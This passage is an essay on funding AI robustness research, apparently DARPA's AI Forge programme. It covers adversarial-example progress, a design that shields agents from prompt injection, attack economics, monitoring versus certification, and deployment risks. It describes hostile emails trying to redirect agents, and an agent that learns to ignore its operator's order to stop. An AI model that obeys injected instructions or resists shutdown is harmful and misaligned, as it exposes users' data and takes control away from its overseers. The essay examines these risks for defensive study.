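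One reply is that researchers have made progress on the toy problem. On RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard, the network from Mądry and colleagues misclassifies about 56 in 100 images under attack, while the leading model from 2024 misclassifies about 26. Part of the gain came from extra training images and computing power, which money can buy. But this progress took about seven years, on tiny photographs and against one narrow kind of attack. Rando and colleagues can fairly call it slow, since the leading model still gets about a quarter of the images wrong.

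Another reply is that a system can be safe even if the model inside it isn't. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to protect an agent without making its language model harder to fool. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program of the steps to take. A second model reads emails and web pages but cannot act. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of information came from, and checks it against rules before the agent sends or changes anything. A request for a file in a hostile email therefore can't add a step to the program. On a standard set of agent tasks, the protected system completed 77% with a security guarantee, while an unprotected one completed 84%. Two of the researchers, Carlini and Tramèr, had also helped make the pessimistic argument.

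The design can't stop a hostile web page from making the agent's summary of that page wrong, and it depends on somebody writing good rules. But it does suggest that the pessimism of Rando and colleagues applies most strongly to funding attempts to train a model that no input can fool.

Partial progress can also be worth funding. One of DARPA's goals is to raise the cost of an attack. Suppose each attempt costs an attacker 50 cents and succeeds 1% of the time, and each success brings in $200. A success costs $50 on average, so the attack is profitable. If a defence cuts the success rate to 0.1%, a success costs $500 and an attacker who wants money should give up. The system can still be broken, and an attacker who gains $10,000 from each success will carry on. Hostile governments, which are among the attackers DARPA has most reason to fear, may not care about the cost at all.

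The difficulty of evaluating progress is a reason to fund evaluation. If researchers can't tell good defences from bad ones, money for new defences will often go to bad ones. Funding should therefore go first to shared tests and skilled attackers. RobustBench has shown that several published defences gave almost no protection. The fourth premise seems safest for this kind of work. Ten years of experience give little reason to believe it holds for research into a general cure for adversarial inputs.

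### A separate budget or part of the job

Pushmeet Kohli, who led DeepMind's work on robust and reliable AI, argued in a 2019 interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours that robustness is a core part of building AI. On that view, a system that fails as soon as conditions change is unfinished. If so, a separate budget could do harm, because product teams might treat robustness as another department's job and ask that department to patch a design that was fragile from the start.

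Much of the evidence supports him. While building a system, developers have to choose training data, set quality thresholds and decide what an agent may do, and no outside research team can make those decisions afterwards. But that doesn't mean all the money should go through product teams. Aircraft makers treat safety as part of the design, yet governments still pay for independent accident investigators.

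Independence is the best reason for a separate budget, since developers want their own defences to pass tests. Outsiders who depend on a company for access aren't fully independent either. METR, for example, needed OpenAI's approval to publish its findings on GPT-5.6 Sol. AI Forge only partly avoids this problem, because it relies on companies for models and computing power, and DARPA told universities that company representatives might help review their submissions.

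Separate funding can also pay for work inside a product or laboratory. Nikolich objects to adding ordinary cybersecurity to AI-driven science as an afterthought, which is close to Kohli's point. She uses her grant to build checks into the computing centres that scientists already use.

How long funding lasts may matter more than who controls it. AI Forge awards run for twelve months, which is enough to test a defence or build a benchmark, but a flaw can go unnoticed for much longer, as the one in Kempe's proof did for eleven years. A funder who takes Hendrycks and colleagues' argument seriously would want to pay people to keep attacking a defence long after its inventors have moved on.

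Mądry prefers monitoring to certification, which raises the question of what a separate budget should buy. Monitoring must continue for as long as a system is in use, so it is an ongoing cost for the operator and a poor fit for a research grant. DARPA leans toward certification in its first set of robustness challenges, since it wants tests that officials can rely on when they certify a system.

The two approaches suit different failures. A hospital that monitors an AI system for reading scans can notice falling accuracy within weeks and stop using the system. Monitoring helps less with an agent that sends a secret file to the wrong person, because the first failure does the damage. Research money could reasonably pay for developing both approaches, while operators pay for the monitoring itself.

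### Faster deployment and wrong aims

Even if all five premises hold, robustness research could make things worse by encouraging people to use AI in more dangerous places. Encouraging such use is a stated aim of AI Forge. DARPA's hypothesis is that such research can speed up the adoption of AI by industry and government, and NSF calls this idea a principle behind the programme's design. Some people who worry about AI safety welcome this. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a post on the forum LessWrong that shares Marge's letter, describes the programme as a crucial step towards getting alignment research into government and military systems.

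The challenge on continual learning shows how the objection could prove correct. DARPA takes the position that the benefits of letting a system learn during a mission outweigh the risks, and asks researchers to address the security problems this creates. A partial solution might persuade a cautious commander to use a system they might otherwise have refused, even though it would still have weaknesses that a system with fixed settings wouldn't.

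Whether funding better defences for military AI does more harm than good depends on whether the military would use these systems anyway. If it would, better defences reduce the harm. If weak defences were the main reason it wasn't using them, total harm falls only if the failure rate drops enough to outweigh the growth in use and in damage per failure. The objection to this funding is weakest against honest measurement, because a good test can also show that a system isn't ready. It is stronger against work whose only purpose is to get a system approved.

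The other danger is that training that preserves a system's skills may also preserve wrong goals, and an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal can be more dangerous than a confused one. Systems still should not be left fragile, since that would expose them to attackers and ordinary accidents. But a funder should not treat resistance to outside pressure as good in itself, because an agent that has learned to ignore suspicious new instructions might also ignore its operator's order to stop.

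AI Forge addresses this danger in its work on control, where DARPA asks for agents that defer to people when their goals become uncertain, and for ways to redirect a running agent or take away its tools. The second round keeps a challenge on whether operators can still steer a system as objectives change. The weak point is that one university may harden an agent while another, with a different grant, studies how to correct it. A funder could require every team that hardens an agent to test whether its authorised operator can still redirect it and shut it down.
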